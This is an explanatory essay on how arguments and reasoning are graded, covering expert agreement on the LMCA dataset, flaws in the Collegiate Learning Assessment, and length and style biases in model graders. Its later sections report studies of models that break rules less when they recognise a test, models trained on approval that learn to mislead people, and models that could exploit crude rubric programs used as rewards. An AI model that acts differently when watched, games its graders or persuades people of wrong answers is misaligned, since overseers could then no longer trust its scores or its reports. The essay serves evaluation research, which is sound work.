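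The results varied a lot between problems. Experts were right 96% of the time on a question about criticising an argument, but only 44% of the time on a probability problem that nearly all the teams got wrong. In that problem, groups A and B have 100 members each, and 20% of A and 60% of B hold a flying licence. The task is to find the probability that a randomly drawn person who has no licence belongs to A. There are 80 people without licences in A and 40 in B, so the answer is 80/120, or 67%. One team said this in a couple of lines. Another wrote out Bayes' theorem in full notation, but worked out the probability for someone who *does* hold a licence and answered 25%. A grader who doesn't do the calculation could easily prefer the second rationale.

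Pairs of experts made the same choice 81% of the time, and pairs of crowd workers 71%. Both rates are higher than we would expect from the graders' accuracy. Two graders who are each right 74.4% of the time and make unrelated errors should agree about 62% of the time (.744² + .256²). Some of the extra agreement must come from easy problems that everyone gets right. The rest probably comes from a shared idea of what a good rationale looks like, which can mislead two graders in the same way.

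That idea is partly about style. Marcoci and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on features such as comparisons with past cases and phrases like "in addition". Its predictions of how often a rationale would win correlated above .5 with the actual results, although it had no ability to follow an argument. On problems outside its training data, it was no better than a word count at predicting which answers were accurate.

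### Choosing the better of two

This experiment used comparative judgement, which is quick and avoids differences in severity between judges. The median choice took crowd workers nine seconds and experts 14. These times were short mostly because the judges had already read the rationales in earlier pairs.

The main drawback of comparing work in pairs is the number of pairs. Comparing each of *n* pieces with every other takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 judgements, which is 4,950 for 100 pieces and 499,500 for 1,000. Marcoci and colleagues tested a shortcut in which graders compare each new rationale with one in the middle of the existing order, then with one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until they find its place. With three graders judging each pair compared, this takes about 1,993 judgements for 100 pieces and 29,897 for 1,000.

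The shortcut assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A would beat C. This held for 90% of the experts' trios and 74% of the crowd workers'. Coin tosses would produce a consistent trio 75% of the time, so the crowd workers' figure doesn't support the assumption. The shortcut's ranking still correlated at .91 with the full ranking when three crowd workers judged each pair, but at .58 when only one did.

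Comparisons also can't show whether the preferred answer is any good. Knowing that a model's legal advice was rated above another model's tells a developer little about whether it is safe to use.

In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) found that people and models agreed more closely when people compared arguments than when they labelled them one at a time. The arguments came from *Question Time*, a British television debate. People first labelled single arguments as political or not, and their agreement with the models had a median alpha of .42, even on arguments the models were sure about. Other people then chose the more left-wing or right-wing of two arguments. Robinson and colleagues turned those choices into a ranking and compared it with rankings based on the scores 22 models gave each argument. Alpha for individual models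 ranged from .52 to .80, and the best reached .86 on pairs where both people and models were confident.

The improvement is hard to interpret because people answered different questions in the two tasks. Pooling many votes into a ranking also hides disagreement between individuals. The three people who judged a pair all agreed only about a quarter of the time. How left-wing an argument is has nothing to do with how good it is, so the study supports using comparison to order things on a subjective scale, but not to test reasoning.

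### Grading the argument instead of the conclusion

For some questions, researchers can't run Marcoci and colleagues' check. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual if nobody knows the correct answer or has an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by arguing. Most philosophical questions and many questions about AI strategy are conceptual in this sense.

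They assume that arguments are easier to grade than conclusions, especially when each argument is a reply to a particular text. For example, philosophers have never settled whether utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total wellbeing they produce, is the right theory of ethics. But if someone defends it only for worlds with a finite number of people, both its supporters and its opponents should be able to see that an objection about infinite populations doesn't apply to that defense.

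The dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), consists of short texts that take a position, critiques of those texts, and experts' ratings of the critiques. The 2025 version has 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. Language models wrote about half the critiques. Graders score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

One of the positions is an argument meant to derive a moral duty from facts alone. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Critique A is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Critique B is that the second premise does, because calling all of Dahlia's beliefs true implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The table gives the average scores from three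 experts, along with Claude Opus 4's scores for Critique A.

| Dimension | What it measures | A, experts | A, Opus 4 | B, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims attacked | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | .03 | .90 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | .07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | How well a reader can pin down its meaning | 1.00 | 1.00 | .97 |
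| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | .02 | .90 | .98 |

Critique A fails because the first premise only reports what Dahlia believes, and anyone can report a belief without sharing it. Opus 4 missed this, which was one of its largest errors on the dataset. The experts could grade both critiques without knowing whether facts alone can ever imply a duty, as Cooper and colleagues' premise predicts. But this is a favourable example, since logic nearly settles it.

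### Why strength and centrality are multiplied

A critique's strength is often hard to tell apart from the centrality of the claim it targets. Suppose someone argues that a voting system is bad because it fails a test they consider very important, but the test is unimportant. This could be a weak attack on the central claim that the system passes every important test, or a successful attack on the claim that it passes this particular test, which hardly matters.

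Cooper and colleagues therefore multiply the two scores, since the product should be low whichever way a grader reads the critique. In a real example about approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, one grader gave a critique .50 for centrality and .67 for strength, and another gave it .34 and .94. The products are .34 and .32, and both graders gave the critique .35 overall.

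A product of .25 means that someone who fully believed the position should be only 75% confident in it after reading the critique. Graders set the overall score by starting from the product and adjusting for insight, clarity and errors.

The rubric also gives an appeal to authority no credit for strength, so "most philosophers reject this" doesn't count against a position. A point that anyone holding the position would already have taken into account doesn't count against it either. If a position has two equally plausible readings and the critique refutes only one, the critique gets a very low score.

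### What happened when six people graded the same critiques

To find out how well experts agree, four graders independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated 43 and 23 of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings, plus some time in writing, discussing their differences and revising their scores. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between two sets of ratings like this:

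*gap = .5 × overall + .2 × (strength × centrality) + .1 × correctness + .1 × clarity + .05 × dead weight + .05 × single issue*

Each term is the difference between the two ratings on that item. If a grader finds a critique too unclear to follow, only clarity and the overall score are included. The table shows the average gap from the graders' final average.

| Ratings | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Individual graders, before discussion | .081 to .127 |
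| Individual graders, after discussion | .058 to .069 |
| GPT-5, the best model tested | .169 |

Discussion can produce agreement simply because people give in, as may have happened on one of Szafran's panels. Cooper and colleagues told graders to change a score only in response to an argument about the critique itself, never because others disagreed. The researchers also kept the original ratings.

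Emery Cooper's scores are better evidence. She rechecked most of them before seeing anyone else's, and her gap from the group's eventual average fell from .123 to .077. So most of her movement towards the group's final view happened without pressure from the group. The evidence is imperfect because her scores are part of the final average, she may have persuaded other graders, and she had made some of her first ratings under an older rubric. It also covers only one of the six graders.

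Most of the large disagreements came from graders reading a text differently or having different views about how much detail a critique needs to refute something, though some were about substance. Large gaps on correctness often arose because a grader had estimated by eye what share of the claims were true and got it wrong, and these gaps were easy to fix.

By the end, graders still differed by more than .3 on only three points. One was a dispute about what a text meant. Another concerned the view that lack of money doesn't make people unfree, because only interference by others can. The critique was that this view implausibly implies that someone whose government removed their legs at birth is unfree to walk, but someone born without legs is not. Overall scores ranged from .35 to .78, depending on how persuasive each grader found the comparison. The third concerned a proposal to move households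 so that every district matched the country's ethnic mix. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. One grader gave it .13 and another .70, because they disagreed about whether the proposal had already allowed for that objection.

Background knowledge complicated grading elsewhere in the dataset. One position compares selecting a deaf embryo with deafening a newborn baby. The critique of it relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it harms a particular person. Philosophers have found serious problems with that view, though many people find it plausible at first. A grader has to decide whether to score the critique as it stands or by how well it would hold up against the standard replies.

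### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

By August 2026, LMCA had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined it with two other tests to give each model a single score:

- **LMCA (60%)** measures how well a model's ratings of critiques match the experts'.
- **ACCoRD (20%)** checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. A model shouldn't think that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. The index uses 567 such checks that people have approved.
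- **DTBench (20%)** has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, the study of rational choice. They cover situations where someone can predict the model's behaviour or where it deals with copies of itself.

A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing. Because the human ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal grader would get about 85 on LMCA. It could get about 100 on the other two, so the ceiling for the whole index is about 91 (.6 × 85 + .4 × 100). On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 (margin of error 2.1). Top scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. DTBench was nearly saturated, since Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of its questions correctly. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would start to saturate in about a year.

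The three parts give different kinds of evidence. DTBench has an answer key because it leaves out questions on which experts disagree. ACCoRD needs no key, but a model with absurd opinions could get full marks if they were consistent. LMCA is the only part that tests the grading of arguments. According to the research group Epoch AI, its score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The score therefore doesn't reflect whether the model is harsher or more lenient overall than the experts.

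Cooper and colleagues built the index with Anthropic because they hope better conceptual reasoning will help people manage the risks of AI. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) disputes this aim, arguing that current models are safe in large part because they are weak at this kind of reasoning.

### Training a model to grade like the experts

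*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to teach a smaller model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to imitate the experts' ratings. The model rates each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first. The critique's score is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, so 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 gives a score of 7.4.

The researchers measured how often a grader ranked two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, giving more weight to mistakes where the expert saw a bigger difference. They split the data in five different ways, training on one part and testing on the rest. Training reduced Qwen's error on every split and closed about half the gap between Qwen and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. On the one split where they trained Qwen for four times as long, its error fell from .111 to .053, compared with .076 after the usual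 training.

Most of the improvement came from spotting bad critiques. In one test set, the expert had rated 100 critiques at .1 or lower. Before training, Qwen rated 29% of those written by language models and 10% of those written by people at .9 or higher. After training, it rated none of them that high.

Qwen may have overrated fluent writing at first and then learned to discount it, which would raise its score without improving its judgement of arguments. To test this, the researchers had the critiques reworded, and the trained model kept its advantage. But it did worse than the untrained model on two of the five splits when the critiques were translated into Mandarin. Longer training might help with Mandarin. It cut the error from .084 to .055 on the one split where they tried it, though the trained model was already beating the untrained one there. So the model hadn't just memorised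 phrases, but it may still rely on cues that survive rewording, such as how specific a critique sounds.

The test also can't show whether a model has better judgement or is just better at imitating the expert. If the expert undervalues some kind of argument, a model that learns to undervalue it too will score higher. The researchers hope to use such graders to train other models, though they expect those models to look for weaknesses in the grader.

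### Whose judgement do the ratings record?

Emery Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings in the 2025 dataset, and she rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the larger one. The totals imply that more than half of those critiques, at least 782, have only one rating. Random errors in her ratings would mostly cancel out in a model's total score, but a consistent preference for one style of argument would not.

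The 2025 paper answers that other experts agree with her better than models do. On 209 critiques that both rated, Caspar Oesterheld's scores differed from her first scores by an average of .139, compared with .208 for GPT-5. This is good evidence that her judgement isn't eccentric by her colleagues' standards. The paper also said the team would probably add more second ratings. The team did, but the dataset grew faster, so the average number of ratings per critique fell from 1.53 to 1.46.

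Her colleagues may share her blind spots. Four of the six graders co-wrote the paper, and the team wrote the rubric and some of the critiques. Graders don't see where a critique comes from, but Cooper and colleagues admit they can often tell when a model wrote it. They also report that the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong, which may well be true but could also reflect favouritism.

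Cooper and colleagues say that clashing intuitions caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation, but they accept that other graders might have produced different results. Graders with similar training would tend to share intuitions, so their agreement is weak evidence that intuitions don't matter. A much better test would be to have philosophers from rival schools rate a few hundred of the same critiques.

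Experts' standards can also change over time. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, reports on a three-year study by Yibo Meng and colleagues, in which 16 philosophy scholars judged anonymous answers to philosophical questions. As the scholars became more familiar with AI and its formal competence, they narrowed what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have learned not to be misled by polished prose, or they may have raised their standards because AI had met the old ones. The standards of LMCA's graders could change in the same way, and having them re-rate some of the oldest critiques would show whether they have.

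Even a perfectly representative panel could be wrong. The estimated ceiling of 85 is based on how well the experts agree, so it accounts for random noise but not for mistakes they all make. If every expert overrated a certain kind of argument, a model that judged those arguments correctly would lose marks.

Cooper and colleagues claim to have reduced subjectivity, though not removed it, by grading arguments instead of conclusions. In their best example, graders disagreed about a critique's conclusion but, after discussion, largely agreed on how strong the critique was. That counts against the suspicion that graders simply reward their own side. But it is one case, and the paper gives no figure for how well the same people agreed about conclusions, so the claim that arguments are easier to grade than conclusions still lacks a direct test.

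Marcoci and colleagues' experiment suggests a way to check graders' ratings against the truth. Researchers could collect arguments about mathematical conjectures from before anyone had proved or refuted them, and have LMCA's graders rate the arguments without knowing the outcomes. Good arguments sometimes support false conclusions, so the ratings shouldn't match the outcomes perfectly. But if, across many conjectures, arguments for the right side scored no higher than those for the wrong side, the graders' agreement would be much weaker evidence that their ratings are sound.

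## Can a score rise without better reasoning?

A grader who likes long, polished arguments today will probably like them tomorrow too, so grading the same work again won't remove the preference. Testing specialists call the result construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that come from something other than the quality the test is meant to measure. A score then has three parts:

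*score = quality + steady irrelevant influences + random error*

Adding more tasks and graders averages out only the random error, so a consistent tendency to score long essays higher remains. If pupils learn that long essays do well and start writing longer ones, scores rise even if nobody reasons any better.

### Essays that look good

In 2005 Les Perelman, who taught writing at MIT, compared the lengths and scores of sample SAT essays. He told the *New York Times* that someone grading by length alone would have been right over 90% of the time. Test makers usually publish samples that are clear examples of each grade, which probably made the link look stronger than it was. Length is also somewhat relevant, since a writer with more to say needs more words.

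Meaningless essays are a cleaner test. In 2014 Perelman and a few students built the BABEL Generator, a program that turns up to three keywords into a grammatical essay with no meaning. Given the word "privacy", it produced an essay that a commercial grading program scored 5.4 out of 6. Researchers at ETS later developed a filter for essays from this generator, but it doesn't make the scoring program any better at following an argument.

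The makers of the Collegiate Learning Assessment (CLA) defended machine grading by comparing it with human grading. *The Collegiate Learning Assessment*, by Klein, Benjamin and colleagues, reports a correlation of .78 between human and machine scores on the test's short essays, compared with .80 to .85 between two human graders. This is good evidence that the machine could replace a human grader on ordinary student essays. But students rarely write fluent nonsense, so the correlation doesn't show how the machine would score it.

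Human graders can also be too easily impressed. Possin (2013), in *A Serious Flaw in the Collegiate Learning Assessment [CLA] Test*, examined an essay that the publisher had presented as high-quality, on whether governments should spend money on preventing crime instead of dealing with criminals afterwards. One argument in the essay is that prevention would have to tackle every cause of crime in every individual, but nobody proposes that. Another is that prison would be cheap if there were few criminals, but prevention would be cheap then too. The essay ends by leaving the matter to lawmakers, police, courts and citizens.

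Possin concluded that the graders were rewarding rhetoric. The publisher's staff called his criticisms "ad hoc", and he replied that the example was their own. One staff member explained that graders train on real student answers at each score level and on a list of good points students might make. Possin's reading of the essay is convincing. But he thought the sample answer to another task was quite good, and two essays can't show how often graders rewarded rhetoric.

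### The good writer who guesses

Aloisi and Callaghan (2018), in *Threats to the validity of the Collegiate Learning Assessment (CLA+)*, looked at how the newer version of the test adds up its marks. They imagined a student who earns 15 of the 18 points on the written task (4 for analysis, 5 for writing effectiveness and 6 for mechanics) and then guesses on all 25 multiple-choice questions. The student has a 27% chance of getting at least three, two and one right in the three sections, which would bring the total very close to the "Proficient" level. The 27% figure may understate the problem, because with four options per question, a guesser gets six or more right in any combination about 62% of the time.

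A student with 17 points on the written task would have a 71% chance of reaching Proficient by guessing. The official description of that level includes identifying logical fallacies and interpreting quantitative evidence, so an employer could easily credit the student with skills they never showed.

Aloisi and Callaghan acknowledge that their estimates of how many students could pass this way are speculative. Their hypothetical student also isn't a bad reasoner, because a 4 for analysis requires using several relevant and credible pieces of evidence. The example is better evidence against averaging the two halves of the test than against the written task.

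They also question what the test measures. The publisher's researchers cited correlations of .53 to .58 between the original CLA and two other critical thinking tests, but Aloisi and Callaghan point out that the CLA correlated just as strongly with reading and science tests in the same study. Kuncel raised the same problem for critical thinking tests in general.

### Coaching and background beliefs

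A test-wise student knows that options containing "always" are often wrong and can rule some out without reading the passage. Coaching can teach tricks like this, but it can also teach reasoning. Richard Hersh, the CLA's co-director, called it a test worth "teaching to" (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2007). He is right if practice memos make students better at weighing evidence, but if graders reward essays like the one Possin criticised, coaching will produce more of them. Kuncel's warning about courses that teach material specific to the test also applies.

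Background beliefs can make a good reasoner miss the keyed answer. Suppose test takers read that a town's shops sold twice as many umbrellas this April as last April, and have to judge the inference "It rained more this April". The keyed answer is "probably true", but someone from a city where tourists buy umbrellas as sunshades might sensibly choose "insufficient data" and lose the mark. Norris and King's interviews with students, described earlier, were a way to find such questions.

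Beliefs are sometimes relevant to what a test measures, though. The Watson–Glaser's controversial passages measure, in part, whether people can keep strong opinions from distorting an inference, but not whether they know an unusual fact about umbrellas.

### Tests that don't count

A student who gains nothing from a test may not try hard. In a 2012 debate published by NILOA, an American institute that studies how colleges assess learning, Trudy Banta and Gary Pike argued that unknown differences in motivation would always spoil comparisons between groups of students.

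SAT scores explained about 70% of the variance in colleges' average CLA scores. Students' ratings of their own effort explained only about another 5%, which Klein and colleagues considered too small to matter much. But that 5% was roughly a sixth of the variance that SAT scores left unexplained, and the CLA's "value-added" scores for colleges were based on that remainder, because they compared students' results with what their SAT scores would predict.

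Klein and colleagues also pointed out that students who do badly may say afterwards that they didn't try, which would make effort look more important than it was. They added that a college that teaches its students to take pride in their work may deserve credit for their effort. That is reasonable, but a test that gives such credit measures diligence as well as reasoning.

In *Measuring learning outcomes in higher education*, Liu, Bridgeman and Adler (2012) avoided the problem with self-reports by randomly assigning students to one of three sets of instructions before a multiple-choice test and an essay. One group read that the scores were only for research, another that scores might affect their own prospects, and the third that scores might affect their college's reputation. The instructions moved average scores by up to .68 standard deviations. The apparent effect of college ranged from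 a gain of .72 standard deviations to a loss of .23, depending on the instructions and the type of test.

ETS (2012), which employed the researchers and sells the multiple-choice test, announced that colleges using such instructions would probably see more accurate and higher estimates of their students' performance. Higher estimates are likely, and so are more accurate ones if first-year and final-year students see the same instructions. If a college motivated only its final-year students, it would appear to have taught them a great deal.

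### Length, confidence and format in language models

Model graders also favor longer answers. For *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo answer the same requests concisely, normally and at length. A model grader chose the concise answer over the normal one 22.9% of the time, and the long answer over the normal one 64.3% of the time. Longer answers may contain more useful information, so some of this preference may have been fair. After a statistical correction for length, the range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%.

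In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj and colleagues compared pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or use of lists. Models trained to predict human preferences chose the answer with more of the feature over 60% of the time, often when people did not. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that people noticed fewer factual errors when answers were assertive.

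Format can also make good reasoning look bad. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Models had to supply an argument's conclusion given its premises, or its premises given its conclusion. A model grader compared the answers with a reference list. Twelve models had F1 scores between .39 and .51, which looks like poor reasoning.

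But F1 penalises extra claims. Suppose a model lists four possible conclusions and one is right. It has found everything on the reference list, but only a quarter of its own list is correct:

*F1 = (2 × .25 × 1) ÷ (.25 + 1) = .40*

If the same model had listed only the right conclusion, it would have scored 1. The instructions were to list all the conclusions the premises support, so giving several was a natural response.

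Kierans and colleagues read the reasoning that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote during the test. The model attempted the task and did not refuse to discuss moral theories, but it listed too many claims and sometimes stated them too generally. It also split two-part claims into halves, which could score zero even if both were right. The researchers then tested five models, most of them newer, with different instructions.

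| Change | Effect on F1 |
|---|---|
| Say how many premises the argument has | Claude Opus 4.5 rose from .51 to .66, Gemini 3.1 Pro from .49 to .67 |
| Ask for only the most likely conclusion | GPT-5.1 rose to .67, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to .20 |
| Remove the source passage | Gemini 3.1 Pro gained .13 to .27, the Claude models changed little |
| Explain what counts as an argument | Three models gained .07 to .11 when the question named the theory, Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't |

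With the best instructions for each model, all five scored between .65 and .68. These scores partly reflect luck, because the best instructions were chosen after seeing the results. In a fairer comparison, every model got the same improved instructions, and the average rose from .51 to .58. GPT-5.1 still led by about .09, so format didn't explain all the differences between models.

Kierans and colleagues conclude that format and framing caused a large share of the low scores, but the direct evidence supports a gain of about .07. Part of that gain may reflect real help, because the number of premises is a clue to what the argument is. The model grader agreed only moderately with a single human grader (a kappa of .52), and no people took the test, so nobody knows what a good score would be. Still, a developer could raise a model's score on this benchmark considerably just by teaching it to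 write shorter lists.

### Remembered answers and recognised tests

The third row of the table shows that the models could often reconstruct an argument without the passage it came from. Kierans and colleagues think the models had already learned these famous arguments, which is very plausible because they come from articles in a free online encyclopedia. If so, the models could recall a conclusion instead of working it out from the premises.

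Evaluators call it contamination when test questions or their answers appear in the training data. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang and colleagues gave models only the description of a software bug and asked which file contained the bug. The models named the right file up to 76% of the time on a popular benchmark, but at most 53% of the time for software outside the benchmark. Easier bug descriptions may explain some of the gap, but much of it is more likely due to memorization.

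A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues varied how much the models' written reasoning treated the situation as a test. The models secretly broke rules less often when they thought they were being tested.

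A model that behaves better when it recognises a test is almost the reverse of a student who stops trying because a test doesn't count. In both cases, the test score is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. However, the evidence on models is mainly about conduct, and it is less clear how often recognising a test changes the quality of their reasoning.

### A rubric that counts "however"

Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, had language models turn written rubrics into small computer programs. This makes grading fast and consistent, and anyone can read the rules. GPT-5.5 wrote a program for 14 qualities of an argument. One of them is how well the argument deals with objections, and the program gives up to five of the ten points for that quality to phrases such as "however", "despite" and "some argue". Two invented arguments show what can happen:

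> **A.** Close the pool. A lifeguard would prevent most accidents, and the town cannot afford one.
>
> **B.** Close the pool. Some argue against this. However, despite what critics say, the pool should close.

Argument A considers an alternative and gives a reason against it, but it gets none of the five points because it contains none of the phrases. Argument B gets all five without mentioning any objections. The program's explanation for that score is "Argument anticipates multiple objections or tradeoffs."

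The program has other rules that are just as crude, such as giving longer text a higher score and counting the letters "so" as a sign of a logical link even inside a word like "person".

Yet on 94 pairs of real arguments, the program picked the one people preferred 81% of the time. GPT-5.5 scored 90% when it read the arguments itself, and a smaller model with the written rubric scored 76%. The program works this well because people who write "however" usually have an objection in mind. If they had a reason to add the word without one, it would stop being a useful sign. Dhole and colleagues warn that models could learn to trigger such checks, especially if developers used the program's scores as a reward in training.

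### When the score becomes a reward

A student who wants better marks might adapt to a rubric over months, guided by a few dozen graded essays. During training, a model writes enormous numbers of answers and becomes more likely to repeat whatever raised its score, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

Suppose a score is the sum of reasoning quality and polish. Among a model's answers, quality has a standard deviation of 1 point and polish has a standard deviation of 2, and the two are unrelated. Their variances are 1 and 4, so the total has a variance of 5. The highest-scoring of 100 answers will on average be about 5.6 points above the mean, and each part contributes in proportion to its variance:

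*gain in quality = 5.6 × 1/5 ≈ 1.1 points*

*gain in polish = 5.6 × 4/5 ≈ 4.5 points*

So quality improves, but by far less than the score suggests. Training is like repeating this selection, each time starting from the kind of answer that won the last round. If extra polish starts to replace reasoning, quality can fall while the score keeps rising.

An imperfect score can still be useful in training. TRACE, the structure score described earlier, helped a small model improve at school mathematics. But the reward also depended on whether the final answers were correct, so the model couldn't succeed just by making its sentences look like parts of an argument.

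Training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, or on a score that imitates it, and had people judge the answers under time limits. The training made the models better at persuading people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. People might have caught more errors with more time, but real graders are often short of time too.

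Model graders also accept a lot of incorrect work, as they did with the university-level proofs discussed earlier, so a developer who used such a grader as a reward would often reinforce bad proofs. Rewards can also affect whether a trace reflects how the model reached its answer.

### Checks that can catch a false gain

The most direct way to check whether style affects scores is to grade the same content written in different styles. An evaluator can write a short and a long version of one argument, or a cautious and a confident one, and confirm that both make the same claims. Any consistent difference in their scores comes from style. If a grader gives the long versions 0.4 points more on average, a new model that writes longer answers and scores 0.3 points higher may not reason any better. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their preference models on pairs like these, which reduced the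 bias but didn't eliminate it.

Developers can also keep one grader out of training. If scores from the training grader rise while scores from the held-out grader stay flat, the model has probably learned to exploit the training grader. Language models share many of their errors, so an expert or a formal checker is a better held-out grader than another language model.

Evaluators can address memorisation by using new questions. The moral-argument benchmark, for example, could use new expert-written arguments that are not in any model's training data. But new questions can still look like test questions, so evaluators who worry that models recognise tests should take some tasks from ordinary use.

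Outcome checks, such as the second version of the clinic question, are the strongest option when a question has a right answer, because good writing can't earn credit for a wrong one. Wen and colleagues could detect the false gain in their study only because they knew the right answers.

A memo about a bus route has no answer key, but an evaluator can still measure how much polish affects graders' judgement. The evaluator puts the same flaw in a plain memo and a polished one, then gives each to different graders. If graders miss the flaw more often in the polished memo, the difference in miss rates is a rough estimate of the effect.

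## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

A grader who has learned not to be swayed by polished writing can judge whether a written argument is good, but not whether it produced the answer. The clinic trace, for instance, doesn't show how the model chose Clinic B. Decades ago, test makers also doubted whether students' written arguments showed how they had reached their answers.

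### Asking students how they chose

Norris and King's test on observation reports is multiple choice, so the answer sheets don't show the students' thinking. Each question gives two statements from a story about a hiking trip or a car accident, and students pick the more believable one, or neither. In one question, Scott points out two swallows. Mary, who has been looking the other way, turns around, glimpses the birds and calls them chickadees. The keyed answer is to believe Scott, because Mary barely saw them.

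Norris and King's *Observation Ability* describes interviews in which each student answered roughly a quarter of the questions and reported their thinking along the way. One student believed neither Scott nor Mary, because neither was an expert like the biologist in the story. Expertise had settled some earlier questions, and the student now looked for nothing else. In another question, Juanita reports sparrows, and Scott gets upset and shouts that he saw swallows. A second student believed Scott, taking his shouting as a sign of confidence.

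Both students chose wrongly for bad reasons, so these questions worked as intended. A question is faulty if students often reason well but answer wrongly, or reason badly but answer correctly. *Controlling for Background Beliefs When Developing Multiple-Choice Critical Thinking Tests* (Norris, 1988) describes a way to find them. Researchers score the thinking that each student reports, correlate those scores with the marks, and revise the questions where the correlation is low. The invented figures below compare the glimpse question with the previous section's umbrella question, which a sensible person from a sunny city might get wrong.

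| Question | Good thinkers who chose the keyed answer | Poor thinkers who chose it | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick glimpse | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 | .70 |
| Umbrellas | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 | −.10 |

Interviews are slow, so samples are small. If Norris and King spread their 100 or so students evenly, about 25 answered each question. With 25 students and an observed correlation of .50, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .13 to .75. Norris and King revised the test over several rounds, which helps. Other test makers have copied the method, including Lopez (2013), who used it on a test for Filipino college students in *Determining the Construct Validity of a Critical Thinking Test*.

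About 175 students who took the test averaged 49%. If they had either known each answer or guessed at random among the three choices, about half of their right answers would have been lucky. But in the interviews, right answers generally came with good thinking, so luck probably played a smaller part. Students who missed the point often chose a wrong option for a definite bad reason, like the one about shouting.

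### Can people report their own thinking?

Interviews could mislead test makers by changing how students think. Norris (1988), in *Informal Reasoning Assessment*, tested this with 343 high school students in five groups. One group took a multiple-choice critical thinking test as usual, and the other four reported their thinking on each question, with different kinds of prompting. Marks did not differ significantly among the five groups, nor did the quality of thinking among the four that reported it. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 69 students, so the study could have missed a difference of a third of a standard deviation between two groups.

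Even if talking doesn't change people's thinking, they may give a false account of it. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that this happens often. In their best-known experiment, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings, and they tended to choose the pair on the far right. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) summarises the claim that people have no access to their own mental processes, so they report a theory about what probably caused their behaviour.

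Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that it depends on what the researcher asks for. People doing long division, for example, can say aloud the thoughts that pass through their attention as they work. Ericsson and Simon's *How to Study Thinking* (1998) distinguishes this from describing or explaining one's thinking, which can change it. People also can't report what never reached their attention, and the position of the stockings probably never did.

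In 2011 Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud slowed people down but had no detectable effect on how well they did. Asking them to explain their thinking improved their performance. There are exceptions, such as Fox and Charness's finding in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes* (2010) that thinking aloud alone helped older adults with a test of visual patterns.

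Norris and King's interviews fall between thinking aloud and explaining. The students talked while they took the test, but the interviewers asked what had led them to each choice and sometimes followed up with leading questions. A student who had guessed could have come up with a good reason afterwards. This matters more for judging whether the student used the principle than for judging whether the student knows it.

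More recent work suggests that correct answers are only loosely linked to good thinking. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd and Sirota, 2021) used questions with a tempting wrong answer. One riddle says that Ben's mother has three children, two of them named April and May, and asks for the third child's name, which is Ben, not June. Across two studies with 201 people, 69% to 80% of the correct answers involved visible reflection, and 72% to 76% of the tempting wrong ones did not. So at least a fifth of the correct answers came without any voiced sign of the careful thinking that such tests are meant to detect.

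### Planting a hint

A reasoning trace resembles thinking aloud, since the model writes it before the answer. Many researchers treat it as an explanation of the answer too. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using such traces regarded them as a way to interpret the model. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for the trace.)

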